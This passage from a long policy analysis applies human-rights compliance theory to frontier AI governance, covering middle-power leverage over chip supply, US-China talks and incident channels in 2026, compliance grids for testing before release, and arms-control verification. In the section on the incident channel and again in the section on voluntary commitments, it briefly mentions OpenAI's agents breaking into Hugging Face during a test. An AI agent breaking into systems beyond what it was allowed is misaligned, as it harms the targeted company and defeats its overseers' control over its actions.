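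| Market access | European Union | Developers that sell in Europe | Power to fine since August 2026 | Partly safety |
| Capital | American and foreign investors | Chinese companies, American ones less so | American limits since January 2025 | Rivalry |
| Electricity and equipment | Canada, Germany, Japan | United States | Ontario's surcharge in 2025 | Retaliation over trade |

### What middle powers could do together

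Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers have to act together because otherwise the great powers will decide matters without them. In AI, the countries in the chip supply chain have the most leverage. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree to supply machines, parts and chips only for data centres whose operators accept safety inspections.

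The physical effect of such a condition would be slow at first, because developers would keep the chips they have and TSMC would keep its existing machines. But those machines need spare parts and regular servicing, which the suppliers could also withhold, and developers replace their chips every few years. The condition would affect American companies as well as Chinese ones, because TSMC makes most of their chips.

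Retaliation would cost the United States more if the five acted jointly. The Netherlands supplied about 1% of American goods imports in 2024, so a punitive tariff on Dutch goods would barely affect American shoppers. The five together supplied about 18%. Washington has other means of retaliation, though. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over many foreign products that rely on American technology. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on American military protection. A Taiwanese government would take an enormous risk by restricting chips to the country it expects to help defend it.

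China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner would move technology and production to China. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. The dispute disrupted carmakers on several continents, even though it involved only one middle power and some of the cheapest chips on the market.

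A coalition of buyers would be less provocative than a supply embargo. Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and India could require the same safety evidence before a developer sells a model to any of their governments or critical industries. Several of them already belong to a network of AI safety institutes that began work in November 2024, so they have somewhere to agree on tests. Developers would probably comply to keep the customers, much as manufacturers design cars to meet European safety rules. But the requirement would not cover models still inside a company, which could pose some of the worst risks.

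The middle powers' strongest source of leverage is their control over the supply of chipmaking machines, which they have used only against China and only at the request of the United States. It would be unprecedented for a coalition to use it against both countries for a purpose neither chose.

### China's bid to lead

China has put far more effort than the United States into appearing to be a responsible leader on AI. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping poorer states use AI. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

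China wants to lead internationally on AI, so it has a reputation to protect. Its offer to host the world's AI organisation would look insincere if it refused to discuss AI safety at all. But the harm to its reputation from refusing a specific safety rule depends on what other governments want from China. Many developing countries want affordable models, training and computing power, and China's free open-weight models serve them well. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia is unlikely to turn away from China because a Chinese company skipped a test for biological weapons risk. A serious accident with a Chinese model would damage China's reputation much more.

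China also declines commitments when they get specific. It signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, but not the governments' declaration in Seoul the following year. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain signed a statement of principles. China and the United States did not sign, and neither faced an obvious penalty.

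### American refusals

The Biden administration sponsored the UN's first general resolution on AI in March 2024, but the Trump administration changed course at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain refused for different reasons, finding the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

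At the UN that September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. A few days later, however, the United States, China and more than 80 other countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which was voluntary and committed them to little.

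The administration does not seem embarrassed by its isolation. A vote of 117 to 2 would trouble a government that wanted the General Assembly's approval, but this one tells its supporters that it protects American companies from foreign bureaucrats, and the vote helps it make that case. Still, American officials have less say in how the panel frames its reports, and China has less competition when it courts the other 117 countries. These losses are small while the institutions have no power, and they would grow if governments began to base their rules on the panel's findings.

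The United States also needs some goodwill abroad, because an executive order of July 2025 set out to promote exports of American AI systems. Those sales depend on foreign governments trusting that Washington will not cut them off, so this kind of reputation matters to the administration. The order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 gave those governments a reason to doubt that. This pressure works against advocates of safety, however, because buyers who worry about losing access are asking for fewer restrictions on powerful models.

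### Arguments for refusing

A government that rejects a rule usually offers a counter-discourse, a justification that some audience will respect. Both the United States and China appeal to sovereignty, but the United States most often cites the race with China and the need for innovation, while China talks more about development.

| Argument | Mainly used by | What it concedes | Closest case in the book |
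|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the race | United States | Restraint might be possible if the rival were restrained too | Counter-terrorism |
| Innovation | United States, companies | Light or later rules may be acceptable | No close match |
| Sovereignty | Both | A state may regulate its own companies | Chinese objections to interference |
| Development | China, many developing countries | Safety matters, but so does catching up | "Asian values" |

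The "Asian values" argument was about whose norm human rights were. Asian governments meeting in Bangkok in 1993 accepted that human rights were universal but said that each region's history and culture had to shape how states applied them. Politicians in Singapore and Malaysia added that order and economic growth should come before Western liberties. The argument lost ground when Asian democrats, including the South Korean dissident Kim Dae-jung, rejected it, and when the 1997 financial crisis damaged the economies cited as evidence for it. The development argument about AI also ranks growth highly, but it is harder to dismiss because poor countries have little computing power and some safety rules would favour the companies already in front. The most convincing answer is to help those countries with testing and access, which costs money but does not require anyone to give up the norm.

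The race argument is closer to the American defence of harsh interrogation after 2001. In both, officials accept a norm for ordinary times but describe an enemy so dangerous that keeping to it would be reckless. An enemy's use of torture does not make torture acceptable, so no agreement with al-Qaeda could have answered the argument for harsh interrogation. But if American developers cannot slow down because Chinese ones would overtake them, a verified agreement that slows both would answer the race argument completely.

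That also makes the race argument testable, because a government that sincerely holds it should be eager to find out whether its rival would accept mutual limits. The Trump administration's conduct is mixed. It rejects global governance but has opened talks with Beijing, and in September 2025 Trump proposed an international system that would use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. The objection that a rule would harm innovation is different, because it applies even if every country adopts the rule. When an official uses both arguments, removing the Chinese threat would leave the innovation objection in place.

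Sovereignty is the most convenient argument for both governments because they can make it without discussing the danger. It lets them reject an outside judge and stay free to be as strict or lax as they like. Neither government openly defends building uncontrollable AI, so critics are in a stronger position than they were in the early years of the human rights movement, when some governments rejected the norm itself.

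### The talks of 2026

The two governments put pressure on each other mainly through tariffs, export controls and accusations of theft, while their pressure over safety has so far been only verbal. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI was on the agenda alongside trade, Taiwan and Iran. After the Beijing meeting, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* gathered the views of specialists, who were unsure how much the newly announced consultation channels would achieve.

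The September visit produced the most definite results. At first it seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the visit. Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet includes both, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

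The fact sheet does not define an "incident". In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but that phrase could be read broadly or narrowly. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into a company in Singapore during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could reasonably claim that it had nothing to report to Washington. A channel also works only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

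The two lists even use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the English version of Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout. Kratsios also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20, whose summit it hosts in December, not to govern AI.

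Xi used the meetings to present China as the more cautious of the two. He told Trump in September that AI should always be under human control and that they could jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November Xi again called for human control of AI, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Xi gives up little by asking for restraint, because he knows that Trump will probably refuse, and China gets credit for having asked.

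Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed on the need for guardrails, but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Both reports rely on Bessent's account of the talks.

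| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | American and Chinese written lists, September |
| Channel for incidents | American and Chinese written lists, September |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication, still to be concluded | Chinese written list, September |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | American fact sheet, September |
| AI "always under human control" | Chinese account, September |
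| Need for guardrails | Trump's remarks, November |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November |

The military promise would matter if it held, because the two governments command the forces that would have to keep it and would not depend on any private developer. But "involved" is vague. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of forty targets is involved in the decision but has very little control over it. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. The promise that President Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 was narrower, since it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing, so a critic can quote it to either of them. If the Shenzhen promise rests only on Bessent's word, Beijing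 could deny having made it, and a future American president could say that Bessent had misread a conversation.

### Are both powers barely exposed?

Much of the evidence supports the common view that outsiders can put little pressure on either country. The United States lost a UN vote by 117 to 2 and changed nothing. After four years of chip controls, China has built up its own industry and made no visible concession on safety. Each can punish a critic far more severely than the critic can punish it, as Norway, Ontario and the Dutch government found. Neither has ratified a treaty that a court or a UN committee could apply to frontier AI. The middle powers that control essential machinery need at least one of the two as a protector or customer.

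But the trade war shows that both governments are vulnerable to each other, and their negotiations show that they recognise this. China's licensing requirements for a few metals closed an American car factory within weeks and helped push Washington to retreat on export controls within a month. Beijing has spent much of 2026 trying to prevent new tariffs and chip restrictions. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to extend their truce beyond January 2027 and discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of trade, according to BigGo Finance.

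The premise that the United States and China are insulated from outside pressure is weaker on material exposure than on social exposure. Both countries are highly exposed materially, mainly to each other, but neither has used its power to ask for safer AI, and no one else with strong leverage wants to use it for that purpose. On social exposure, the premise is nearly right about the current American administration. It is only partly right about China, which wants admirers but has found many who do not ask about frontier safety. American social exposure could change with the next president, since the Biden administration cared about leading on AI safety and the rest of the world would probably welcome a return to that position.

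The United States and China could use the exposure that exists by including AI safety in their trade negotiations. Washington could, for example, allow more chip sales to Chinese data centres that accept inspections, and Beijing could offer steady supplies of rare earths if American developers accepted inspections too. This would give each side a material reason to keep a promise that neither would keep for the sake of its reputation. It would also make cooperation on safety vulnerable to their other disputes. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed about three months later. The pause did little harm to negotiations over emissions, but three months would be a long time to go without talks after an AI incident.

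## What do the conditions predict when they are combined?

Most governments do well on some scope conditions and badly on others. The United States is a democracy with a powerful state, but it is hard for outsiders to pressure, and private companies would have to do most of the complying. In the conclusion of the 2013 book (chapter 15), Thomas Risse and Kathryn Sikkink deal with such mixed cases by sorting the conditions into two pairs. Statehood and centralization determine how able a state is to comply, and regime type and vulnerability determine how willing it is.

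### The two grids

Each pair forms a grid that rates the probability of compliance as high, middle or low. The first grid covers ability:

| | Centralized implementation | Decentralized implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated statehood | High | Middle |
| Limited statehood | Middle | Low |

The second covers willingness:

| | High vulnerability | Low vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic regime | High | Middle |
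| Authoritarian regime | Middle | Low |

Both grids count favourable conditions, so two give a high rating, one gives a middle rating and none gives a low one. This makes the grids easy to use but hides differences among states with a middle rating. A capable government that has to change the habits of a million households gets the same rating for ability as a weak government that only has to stop its own executions, although they need quite different help.

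The ratings are also ordinal judgements, which rank cases without measuring the distance between them. Compliance is more probable with a high rating than a middle one, but a middle rating could mean a 30% or a 60% chance of compliance. Risse and Sikkink give no rule for combining a state's two ratings into one.

Risse and Börzel's table of statehood and regime type implies that a state will mostly comply only if it is both willing and able, so the weaker of the two decides the result. That is sensible up to a point, since a government that could test every model but does not want to will probably test none. But Georgia, Haiti and Lebanon are exceptions in their own data, because all three had limited statehood and did not systematically violate civil rights. Averaging the ratings for willingness and ability would allow for such cases, but it would also give a fairly good score to a very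 capable government with no intention of complying.

### Testing before release in three countries

Suppose a government has promised to make sure that developers follow the norm of testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Canada can serve as the democratic middle power. It is home to Cohere, one of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments.

| | Statehood | Implementation | Ability | Regime | Vulnerability | Willingness |
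|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Consolidated | Decentralized | Middle | Democratic | Low | Middle |
| China | Consolidated | Decentralized | Middle | Authoritarian | Low | Low |
| Canada | Consolidated | Decentralized | Middle | Democratic | High | High |

On this first reading, all three countries have consolidated statehood because each government can make a company obey an order. Risse and Börzel's data rate China's statehood as incomplete, but that rating covers the whole country, and Beijing already requires companies to get clearance before they launch a chatbot. Implementation is decentralized in all three because the state would make the promise but private developers would run the tests.

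The United States gets a low rating for vulnerability because hardly anyone abroad who wants safer AI can penalise it for refusing, and the current administration does not mind losing votes at the UN. China cares more about its reputation, but the governments it wants to impress seldom ask about frontier safety. Canada is vulnerable to both economic and reputational pressure because it sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024 and has long tried to be a respected member of international organisations.

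The grids therefore make Canada the most likely of the three to comply and China the least. Canada's record does not clearly support this prediction. Its proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The government had set up an AI safety institute two months earlier with C$50 million over five years, which is less per year than the American testing centre gets. Cohere's safety framework received the lowest score of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Cohere's models are some way behind the frontier, which makes the low score less alarming but also points to a problem with applying the grids to middle powers, since neither grid takes into account whether the developers are in the country. Most of the powerful models that Canadians use come from American companies, and Ottawa cannot easily inspect those before release.

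### How much depends on each placement

The grids count favourable conditions, so changing any one placement moves a rating by exactly one step. A single disputed judgement could therefore change any result, and several of these judgements are open to dispute.

| Change to the first reading | United States | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of developers counts as centralized implementation | Ability rises to high | Ability rises to high | Ability rises to high |
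| Judging frontier models counts as an area of limited statehood | Ability falls to low | Ability falls to low | Ability falls to low |
| Exposure to the other great power counts as high vulnerability | Willingness rises to high | Willingness rises to middle | No change |
| Vulnerability counts only if the pressure favours testing | No change | No change | Willingness falls to middle |
| Autocracy does not count against a state that regulates companies | No change | Willingness rises to middle | No change |

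The case for calling implementation centralized grew stronger in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed with them on dates for carrying out the September accord. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Implementation of a ban on genital mutilation is less centralized, because no government could settle the details by meeting six representatives of the families.

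For testing before release, "centralized" is probably the better label, because at that point one company still controls even an open-weight model. But the label covers only half of the condition. If the US government promises tests, it still depends on companies it does not own to run them, and the grid has no place to record that dependence.

The argument for limited statehood is that a government may be able to close a company but unable to judge whether its tests were any good. The American centre's small budget and vacant directorship support this. The evidence suggests accepting both arguments, which leaves the United States at its original rating of middle ability, but for a different reason. In the original rating, the state was strong and the companies were the difficulty. Now the small number of companies helps, and the difficulty is the state's lack of expertise. The remedy therefore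 changes from getting control over many actors to hiring people who can judge tests.

Vulnerability is harder to place on the grid. The United States and China have both made concessions to each other over rare earths and chips, which suggests that both are vulnerable to pressure. If so, the grid rates American willingness as high, but the voluntary federal scheme doesn't show high willingness. The mismatch arises because the grid is built on the assumption that any pressure favours the norm, and neither country has used its leverage to ask for testing.

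Canada's case shows that the assumption can fail. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian digital services tax that fell mainly on large American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A strict Canadian rule on testing American models could provoke the same response, and Canada's exposure to American pressure would then make it less likely to enforce the norm. If pressure counts only when it favours testing, Canada loses its high rating.

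China's rating for willingness depends on what regime type is supposed to measure. China is rated lower because it is an autocracy, although weapons tests do not threaten the Party's power. If autocracy is not counted against it, China moves to the middle, level with the United States. This seems closer to what the two governments have done so far, since both accept the idea of testing for catastrophic risks and neither requires developers to pass such a test.

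Which of these disputes affect the predictions depends on how the two ratings are combined. If the weaker rating decides, accepting the argument about a handful of developers would raise Canada from middle to high but change nothing for the United States or China, where willingness is the weaker rating. If the two ratings are averaged, all three countries improve. Using the weaker rating seems more realistic for a deliberate policy such as testing, because being able to act makes little difference if a government has not decided to.

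### Companies

A company has no regime type, so Risse and Sikkink trace its willingness to comply mainly to its vulnerability. Its ability to comply depends on whether its managers can get the rest of the organisation to follow their decisions. Managers at frontier developers can easily do this for testing before release because the chain of command is short, and OpenAI's management showed with GPT-6.1 Astra that it could stop a launch. However, a company may not know how to detect a danger, and neither grid measures this.

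Willingness varies more. Risse and Börzel note that for companies with a well-known brand, social and material vulnerability often go together, because customers who disapprove can stop buying. By that reasoning, OpenAI should be more willing than Google, which has many other sources of income, and Google should be more willing than DeepSeek, whose models foreigners can run without dealing with the company. The grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index follow that order. But Mistral failed too, although it is much smaller than Google and losing customers ought to hurt it more. A small company may attract less attention, and its vulnerability makes little difference until somebody puts pressure on it.

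The December deadlines give the theory an easy early test. All six companies can hire an auditor by giving one instruction, and the government can buy from them, investigate them or restrict their exports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force had told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The grids would therefore predict that nearly all the companies will meet the deadlines.

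Success would be weak evidence about testing, though. According to Stan, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. A better test of willingness would come when an auditor finds a fault that would delay a profitable model.

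### Which means suit which conditions

The book's four mechanisms (coercion, incentives, persuasion and capacity-building) suit some actors better than others. The last column of the table below applies the book's expectations to testing before release.

| Situation | Means the book favours | What it would look like for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Capable democracy | Legal enforcement and shaming | Lawsuits, state laws and hearings in the United States |
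| Autocracy | Sanctions and rewards | Chips or market access for China in return for inspected tests |
| Willing but unable | Capacity-building | Money and trained testers for Canada's institute |
| Powerful state | Little from sanctions alone | Neither the United States nor China gives way to outside threats |

The advice for the United States is the easiest to follow because courts and legislators are already at work there and do not need foreign leverage. But making a duty legally binding does not help everywhere. *Institutional overlap and comparative effectiveness*, a chapter that compares binding court judgments with the non-binding findings of UN human rights committees, argues that the effect of legal force depends partly on regime type and how burdensome compliance is expected to be. A binding duty to run a set of tests might therefore work well in California, while a binding duty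 to keep a finished model off the market would meet far more resistance in the same courts.

The conditions conflict for China. It should respond to incentives because it is an autocracy, but it should also be able to resist them because it is a great power. Risse and Börzel doubt that sanctions alone would change China's behavior, even if the whole international community imposed them. One way to resolve the conflict is to distinguish punishments from rewards. A powerful state can resist a threat partly to show that threats do not work on it, but it can accept something it wants without looking weak. Chip sales in exchange for inspections would be such a reward, though only the United States and its allies could offer it.

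Incentives can also backfire when used on democracies. Risse and Börzel, citing earlier work by Goodman and Jinks, suggest that a democracy may find incentives insulting because it already sees itself as a state that keeps the rules. The Trump administration's anger at European digital rules is consistent with this, but money would explain it equally well, since American companies would pay the fines.

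Capacity-building is the natural remedy for a government that wants to check developers' tests but cannot. The White House's June order builds some capacity. It told agencies to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, and to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry find and fix software flaws. These measures mainly help defend computer systems against capable models, and do less to help officials judge whether a developer tested its model well.

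The Federation of American Scientists' plan for outside assessors would address that need more directly. It copies FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services. The Federation concedes that another layer of review would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres it has in mind already work for the Defense Department. If the Federation is right, the United States could move out of limited statehood in this field fairly quickly.

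### Can one means crowd out another?

In chapter 6 of the 2013 book, the legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks warn against governments using every available means at once, because one can crowd out another. They distinguish material inducement, persuasion and acculturation, which is adopting the behaviour of those around you because of social pressure to fit in. If an actor follows a norm because it believes in it or wants respect, a reward or penalty may lead it to weigh gains and losses instead, and it may then do less.

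*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes the best-known example. Six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents ten shekels, then about $3, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents who used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now thought they were paying for the extra time. When the centres dropped the fine, parents kept arriving late.

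In another experiment, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same two economists gave students a 50-question test. Students paid nothing for their answers got about 28 right on average. Those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got only about 23, while those paid a whole shekel got about 35. The harm done by the small incentive is discouraging for California's SB 53, whose maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover, which is harder to treat as a fee.

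The analogy is imperfect because companies do not feel guilty, but their employees may, and some developers' safety work depends on researchers who would do more than the law requires. If lawyers take over writing safety frameworks, those researchers may have less say in what the company promises. A legal duty also makes voluntary good conduct harder to see. When only some companies published a framework, job applicants could use it to tell which ones cared about safety. Once the law requires all large developers to publish one, applicants need another way to tell.

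There is some evidence of a more mundane kind of crowding out, caused by legal risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that any commitment agrees with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible advice for a client who expects a subpoena, and a cautious client would promise less. But a company could follow it while caring as much about safety as before. It is also evidence only of what lawyers recommend, which companies do not always follow.

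Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 made it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework. The timing fits the idea that legal exposure discourages companies from making demanding commitments. But Anthropic complained at the time that there was too little regulation, which would be odd if it had weakened its commitment because of the law.

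The evidence on the other side is at least as good. The six companies in the White House accord added dates to their pledges in December, when California was suing OpenAI, the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers, and a new Congress was preparing to investigate them. OpenAI asked California for a stricter law after the Hugging Face break-in. These events fit the shadow of hierarchy, in which companies offer more because they fear something worse, better than the idea that companies stop volunteering once governments start to compel them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation, but it is doubtful that the companies would have taken that step in a year without threats.

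The design of the American laws may also limit the damage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys the three state laws, which leave much of a framework's content to the developer. Psychologists who study motivation generally find that people resent controls less when they keep some choice over how to do a task. If this holds for research staff, these laws should harm their motivation less than a detailed list of compulsory tests would.

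A researcher could test this directly by scoring safety frameworks from before and after January 2026 and comparing the developers above SB 53's revenue threshold with those below it. If the larger companies' promises became vaguer while the smaller companies' did not, the law would be a plausible cause. The result would be suggestive at best, because there are few companies on either side of the threshold and they copy one another.

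Export controls can also punish a developer for what its tests reveal. After the order against Anthropic's Fable 5, the next developer to find a weakness in its own safeguards will know that it might lose its foreign customers if it tells the government. It could fix the weakness, as the government would want, or search less hard for weaknesses. Developers could also give the federal centre less access to their models, since they provide that access voluntarily. A drop in the number of unreleased models they submit would be a warning sign.

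The chip controls have not visibly stopped voluntary safety work in China. The Chinese industry's safety pledge and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework both came more than two years after the controls began. That work might have gone further without the controls, but so far American pressure seems to have damaged trust between the two governments more than it has damaged Chinese researchers' own interest in safety.

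## Does a model of human rights change fit a contest over technology?

Export controls, chip inspections and a channel for reporting incidents to a rival resemble Cold War arms control more than the campaign against Pinochet. Even well-chosen scope conditions are of little use if governments restrain AI for reasons unrelated to socialization.

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the spiral model itself to AI, autonomous weapons or cyber operations. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda, postpones the study of socialization until the institutions that govern AI are more solid.

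### What researchers have applied instead

Researchers on these subjects more often use the norm life cycle, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in 1998. In the first stage, campaigners or governments promote a new norm. Once enough important states accept it, others follow in a "cascade", and in the last stage, states take the norm for granted. *Taming the ‘Wild West’*, an E-International Relations article on cyberspace, calls this the model scholars use most often to explain new norms. The life cycle mainly explains how a norm spreads among states, so it is less useful for predicting whether a developer will keep a promise than the spiral model, which follows a single violator.

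Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, use the life cycle to assess 13 sets of norms. They argue that a norm must be adoptable, verifiable and enforceable to affect what states do. The initiatives often agree that existing international law applies to military AI, but they agree on little else that could guide a government. Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025) apply the same model to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge on matters such as transparency and inclusion.

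Research on cyber operations is older and fairly discouraging. Hollis and Finnemore (2017), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, observed that calls for cyber norms had become ubiquitous. A German study, *Transnationale Verantwortung und Normemergenz im Cyberraum* ("Transnational responsibility and the emergence of norms in cyberspace"), looked for one such norm, the duty of due diligence, in four short case studies and a dataset of cyber conflicts. It found signs of a norm concerned with past incidents, but hardly any effect on future conduct. Frontier AI needs a norm that shapes future conduct, since a developer cannot undo a catastrophe.

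Norms can also grow out of what armies do. AutoNorms, a project described in the EU research database CORDIS, studies how practice shapes norms on autonomous weapons before diplomats reach any agreement. If soldiers routinely approve a computer's targets in a hurry, that may become the accepted meaning of "human control". The spiral model starts with a norm that someone violates, so it does little to explain a bad practice that becomes normal before anyone objects.

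### Arms control without socialization

Two rivals can both give up a weapon without believing that owning it is wrong, as long as each prefers mutual restraint to a race and can catch the other cheating. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement on frontier AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed under START to cut their means of launching nuclear weapons. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, in 2023, alleging American violations, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

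*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between two countries. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the time a cheating country would need to catch up shrinks every month, even though neither country's AI models have improved. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The other country then has less time to respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In the model, once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating, and the pause is no longer worthwhile.

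| Assumption | How long both countries can support the pause |
|---|---|
| Basic example | Until month 18.9 |
| Both also do safety research and can verify it | Until month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from national data, so the dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism would work with other numbers, and it does not depend on shame. If Gan is right, campaigners should worry less about either government's reputation and more about the price of inspections.

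Gan leaves out a problem with inspections, though. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. An inspector who sees enough of a data centre to rule out a secret training run may also learn how to sabotage the centre or copy its methods. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to give up a technology's valuable civilian uses to limit its military ones. A country can give up missiles without losing much else, but limiting the chips that train dangerous models could also restrict civilian uses such as running hospital software.

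Inspectors also find it much easier to count chips than to judge models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. The draft agreement on superintelligence therefore concentrates on hardware and would put the vast majority of AI chips in monitored facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars evading such checks.

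### How landmines lost their respectability

Arms control and socialization can work together. States promised in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use chemical weapons, but many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, a form of reciprocity. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production and possession. An essay from the Hoover Institution attributes the Convention's strength to both intrusive inspections and a taboo against chemical weapons.

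Anti-personnel landmines are a better test of stigma because campaigners had to create the stigma. Armies regarded mines as legal, useful and defensive for most of the weapon's history. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer 2020) describes how the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began in 1992, changed that view. The campaign published data from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and listed the governments that opposed a ban. Studies also questioned whether mines affected the outcome of wars.

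UN talks on anti-personnel mines, which required consensus, ended in 1996 with only partial restrictions. Canada then started a separate process in which only states that supported a ban could vote. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States tried to weaken the text. After 14 months of negotiations, governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Rosert and Sauer report that it almost completely halted the use, production and trade of the mines and influenced even states that had not joined. The United States never joined, but its forces hardly used these mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

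Reciprocity alone doesn't easily explain this, since many countries gave up mines without asking a rival to do the same. But the war in Ukraine showed the limits of stigma. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russian forces were responsible for most of the documented mine use there in 2023. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had accepted the norm for years, decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

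Frontier AI is more valuable to the great powers than landmines were, so stigma alone will probably not make any of them give up a decisive advantage. It could still influence whether they adopt measures that require little sacrifice, such as testing for biological weapons risks. It could also make cheating on an agreement more embarrassing, which would help compliance a little where inspections are weak.

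### Is there a norm to spread?

When General Pinochet took power in 1973, his critics could quote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no state had voted against in 1948. They could also appeal to democracies that mostly followed it at home. Frontier AI has no comparable text, and support for strict rules has wavered. CSIS notes that OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models in 2023, then opposed California's much milder SB 53 two years later. The European Union comes closest to a group of states that could set an example, but it has few frontier developers.

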